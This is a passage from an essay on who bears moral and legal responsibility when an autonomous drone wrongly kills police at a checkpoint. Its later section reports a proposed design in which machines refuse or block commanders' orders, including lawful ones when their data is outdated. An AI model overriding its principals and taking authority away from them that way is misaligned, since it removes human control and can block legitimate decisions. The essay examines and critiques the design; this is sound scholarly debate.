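| Operator | Saw blue flashing lights on the video ten seconds before the drone fired | Stop the attack |

The strike is unlawful because the army failed to do everything feasible to check its target. Its own analyst knew that the soldiers had gone.

Any one of the five could have prevented the deaths, but none of them knew all the relevant facts. The engineer knew nothing about the junction, and the analyst knew nothing about the software. On Miller's account they share responsibility, but not equally. Other things being equal, Miller would punish commanders more than subordinates, but here the manager and the analyst each withheld decisive information, while the operator had ten seconds to make sense of some lights.

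The army could give each of them a duty. The manufacturer's staff would have to report every known weakness to the units using the drone, and the analyst would have to withdraw a target as soon as its status changed. The commander would have to obtain both kinds of information before signing, and the operator would have to stop the attack if anything looked wrong. Under Australia's policy of naming an accountable officer for each AI function, one officer would be accountable for the recognition software, but somebody must also connect the software's weakness with the news from the junction. Miller gives commanders that job, describing them as the link between what analysts know and what operators do.

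The joint-action account fits the engineer less well than the others, because a joint action needs a shared end, and someone who wrote software three years ago may have no opinion about this war or this junction. Miller says that designers who knew about a danger share responsibility for the outcome. That seems right, but they are responsible because they knew and stayed silent, which would be wrong even outside a joint action.

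Some philosophers would also blame the organisation itself. Their case is clearest when a procedure produces a result that every member opposed, as when the three employees voted on the safety device. Blaming the organisation would mainly mean requiring it to compensate the victims and change its procedures. The burden would fall on those who took part in the decision, including a member who voted against it and stayed, but not on a cook at the same base. Blaming the organisation could help the victims' families even if no individual did much wrong. In the checkpoint case, though, an army could accept this blame to protect the analyst, by paying compensation and ending the investigation.

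Miller also considers making a whole unit criminally liable, with the unit defined as the people who were jointly at fault. This could include someone who only failed to report a colleague. Such liability could cover many small failures that would not be crimes by themselves.

### When the operator has no time

Ten seconds may be too short for the operator to bear much blame. Miller would ban lethal weapons that nobody can override once they are active, and finds it hard to see why anyone would design them. One obvious reason is that an enemy can jam the radio links needed to override a weapon.

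Miller would accept some weapons that attack unless a person stops them. Against a mass air raid, for example, the operator could decide once, at the start, whether to let the system fight, without judging each aircraft separately. The decision is harder when a single attacker is close to civilians and the operator has time to press the stop button but not to make an informed decision. Miller thinks the right answer may vary between military settings. If commanders expect such cases, they should decide together beforehand whether to use the weapon, and they then share responsibility for what it does.

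### The responsibility gap

There was plenty of blame to share in the checkpoint case, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there might be no one to blame for what a sufficiently independent weapon does.

Suppose the engineer tested the drone thoroughly and found no confusion, the analyst had no news of the police, and nothing on the video looked odd. But since its last test, the drone has learned from its missions to treat anyone standing beside a certain type of van as a soldier. The police arrive in such a van, and the drone kills them. The engineer did not write that rule and the commander could not have predicted it, so blaming either would punish them for something outside their control. Nobody can blame or punish the drone. Yet the deaths differ somewhat from those caused by a bomb with a broken fin, because the drone worked as its designers intended and selected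 these people as targets.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman explains Sparrow's argument that a just war requires someone to be properly responsible for unjust killing. On this view, a weapon that makes this impossible is wrong to use, however accurate it is, because greater accuracy would make such deaths rarer but still leave nobody responsible for them.

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, considers this picture incoherent, because a drone that really made decisions would be responsible for them. If the drone is not responsible, it has not really decided anything and is carrying out decisions that many people made earlier. In a blog post, *what the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". Leveringhaus (2018), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, likewise describes the weapons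 as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, had already acknowledged that the case for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker if they are only the means by which people kill, though still strong enough to justify a ban.

Robillard's argument is a good reason not to blame the drone, but Sparrow never wanted to blame it. Many people made decisions that led to the rule about the van, but none of them chose that rule. An investigator would still have to find out which of them, if any, did something wrong.

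Miller argues more convincingly that people are responsible for what follows when they use a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable. The commander did not choose the rule about the van, but somebody chose to use a drone that kept learning after its tests. They could have frozen its software during missions and retested it after every update. They could also have kept it away from civilians or given it a smaller warhead.

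Miller's earlier policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), states flatly that there is no gap in moral responsibility, even if there is one in law. The later article says only that there is "arguably" no moral gap, which is the safer claim. A commander who takes a reasonable risk after careful tests and gets unlucky has to explain that risk, but has not done the same wrong as one who ignored a warning.

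Schieman replies that no soldier has ever been independent in the sense Sparrow's argument requires, because soldiers fight for a community's ends and share responsibility with those who direct them. Steven Green, a US soldier in Iraq, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived its rules on criminal records to enlist Green, who later told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and the battalion commander about wanting to kill. His guilt does not reduce the guilt of the leaders who left him on duty. Schieman infers that commanders must judge whether a soldier or machine can use violence discriminately, and that sophisticated weapons make this burden heavier. The comparison with Green works for a drone with bad test results, but not for the drone that learned the rule about the van, because there were no warning signs.

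Heller points out that human soldiers leave the same gap. A soldier who fires at an ambulance, honestly believing it is a tank, has not committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly careless. Heller therefore thinks critics need to show that autonomous weapons would cause more killings of this kind than soldiers do. This is the most convincing reply to Sparrow, because nobody thinks that honest mistakes make it wrong to use human soldiers. But the answer then depends on how often soldiers and autonomous weapons go wrong. One soldier's mistake usually affects one place, whereas every drone running the same software may share the same fault.

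### Command responsibility in law

Heller explains that, under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The knowledge test is harder to meet for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

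This rule does not apply directly to a machine's acts. A drone has no intentions or knowledge, so it cannot commit a crime, and nearly all scholars agree that it does not count as a subordinate. The commander can be responsible under the rule only if a human subordinate committed a crime with the drone. If the operator at the checkpoint recognised the police and let the drone fire anyway, the commander could be responsible for failing to prevent or punish that crime. If everyone made an honest mistake, there was no crime, so the rule does not make the commander responsible.

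In his own version of the police case, Heller thinks a programmer who fully understood the software's weakness could be guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime, although the officer who activated the weapon could not. Convicting the programmer may be harder than he thinks, because the court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and an engineer who knows that the software sometimes confuses uniforms does not know that the army will send it to a police checkpoint. Customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness, which better describes the engineer's state of mind. If the engineer was guilty, the manager might be too, as a civilian superior.

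Critics also worry that with so many people involved, prosecutors could never work out whose commander to charge. Heller answers by citing the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia's ruling in the Naser Orić case, under which prosecutors do not have to name the main perpetrators if they can show that those people belonged to a unit under the superior's control. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons create a new gap only when nobody can identify the guilty person and that person's group has no superior.

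The law of command responsibility also favours commanders who use machines. If a soldier deliberately murders six police officers, a commander who negligently missed the warning signs can go to prison. If a drone kills them because the commander negligently failed to read its test results, there may be no underlying crime, so command responsibility does not apply. The commander's own negligence is not normally enough for a war crime either. Schieman considers shared moral responsibility and command responsibility sufficient to locate blame. That may be true of moral blame, but command responsibility can fail to assign legal blame when no soldier has committed a crime.

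A state could close much of that gap by making it an offence under its own military law to use a weapon without checking its known limits. This would put the official duties that Miller proposes to practical use. The law also becomes easier to apply after the first disaster, since a commander who sends the same drone to another checkpoint a week later can hardly claim not to have known the risk.

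### People who choose not to shoot

Each of the five people in the checkpoint case could have stopped the attack or refused to go along with it. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but states draw the line in different places. Grimal and Pollard write in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021) that a US soldier may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful. In German practice, an order must also respect human dignity and be useful to the service.

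*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) focuses on lawful attacks. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never requires it. Shany and Shereshevsky retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which a half-dressed enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but did not feel like shooting a man who was so visibly "a fellow-creature".

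A machine that attacks every lawful target removes that choice. Arkin's ethical governor does this explicitly, because its designers turned permission to attack into an obligation. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that this could replace selective force with the full amount the law permits, against every target, all the time. They value a person's ability to decline to fire for any reason, even on a whim, because it means neither the attacker nor the target has to regard the outcome as fixed. Their argument therefore does not depend on soldiers being kind.

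They accept two limits to the argument. Machines might reduce suffering so much that using them is right despite the loss of choice. They also accept that engineers might one day build machines that sometimes hold back, though they see few signs that anyone plans to.

Their argument is weaker for attacks from a distance. The pilot in Ekelhof's example could not see through the cloud, so there was nobody in view to pity. But other people in the process can also show restraint. A council can leave a class of targets off its list, and a commander can spare a lawful target within a permitted class. If an autonomous weapon chooses the individual targets, the council can still exclude whole classes, but perhaps nobody will ask whether a particular target is worth attacking.

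Shany and Shereshevsky object less to decision support systems, because the person who receives a recommendation can still reject it. They consider this formal power important even if people usually defer to the software, just as criminal law holds soldiers responsible for acts committed under heavy pressure. That seems too generous to a review as brief as the one unnamed Israeli officers described for Lavender, because the reviewer can spare the target but learns almost nothing that could give them a reason to do so.

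### How well people judge in combat

Heller thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and stays calm. In one experiment, US military cadets had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding either guns or harmless objects such as drills. They wrongly chose to shoot more often after seeing the faces of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another, Patriot operators judged the same information about an aircraft differently depending on the order in which it appeared.

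Mercy does not prevent mistakes like these, which kill many civilians. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50 per cent for Afghanistan. Soldiers also carry out massacres, so people often do not use their ability to refuse an unlawful order. Even sparing a lawful target can get people killed. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the German would tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

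These findings show the harm that keeping human choice might cause, but they do not refute Shany and Shereshevsky, who assume for the sake of argument that machines could follow the law better than people. Suppose that in 100 engagements soldiers mistakenly kill ten civilians and spare five enemy fighters, while drones would kill four civilians and spare no fighters. Using drones would save six civilians and kill five more fighters. Many people would accept that exchange, and the first limit allows it. The real numbers are hard to find, partly because shots not fired are rarely recorded.

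Heller would move human judgment to an earlier and calmer stage, an approach the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". People would choose lawful targets and confirm that the weapon performs at least as well as soldiers before anyone activates it. They would have time to think and would be less tired and afraid. But there was also time to think before the strike on the school in Minab, and repeated reviews still missed the outdated entry. Certification the day before the police arrived at the junction would have missed them too.

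### Machines that refuse orders

Grimal and Pollard propose that machines should refuse too. Their "robot rules of engagement" are a design for future AI systems that receive or monitor orders, and nobody has built it. The machine would first confirm that an order is authentic. It would then keep checking distinction, proportionality and precautions for as long as the order was in force. Next it would compare the order with other treaties, military manuals and national policy, and look for signs of human failings such as revenge. If the order failed a check, the machine would respond in one of three ways:

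- **Passive refusal:** it tells the person who gave the order about the problem, and allows a similar order.
- **Active refusal:** it rejects the order at once, but allows a similar one.
- **Preventative refusal:** it rejects the order and blocks similar ones.

How a machine refuses would depend partly on how serious the order was. Passive refusal is close to advice, while preventative refusal takes authority away from the commander. A machine with outdated information could keep rejecting lawful attacks unless two people could override it together, as with Arkin's governor.

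Grimal and Pollard compare their design to the system that stops a pilot from stalling an aircraft. They acknowledge that a faulty system of that kind led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet. A stall is also easier to detect than revenge. A machine might detect that an order departs from policy, but the commander may have had a good reason that was not in the machine's data.

They extend the test to an order to launch nuclear weapons, which crews now check mainly for authenticity. The machine would have to judge within minutes whether the attack was lawful, and an enemy who learned how to trigger a refusal could disarm a country without attacking it.

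A machine that can refuse orders would still help prevent some crimes. Soldiers may obey an order to fire on people they can see are civilians because they are angry or because they fear their superiors, and a machine has neither motive. But refusal would address only part of Shany and Shereshevsky's concern, since the machine would normally carry out a lawful order that also fits national policy, including one to kill the man holding up his trousers.

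The machine also relies on information that people supply. If a headquarters classified police officers as fighters, an order to attack the checkpoint could pass every test. The analyst and the operator might know that the classification is wrong, and an army that wants them to speak up could let either of them suspend an attack without first proving it unlawful. The commander could still order the attack, but only after hearing the objection and under their own name.
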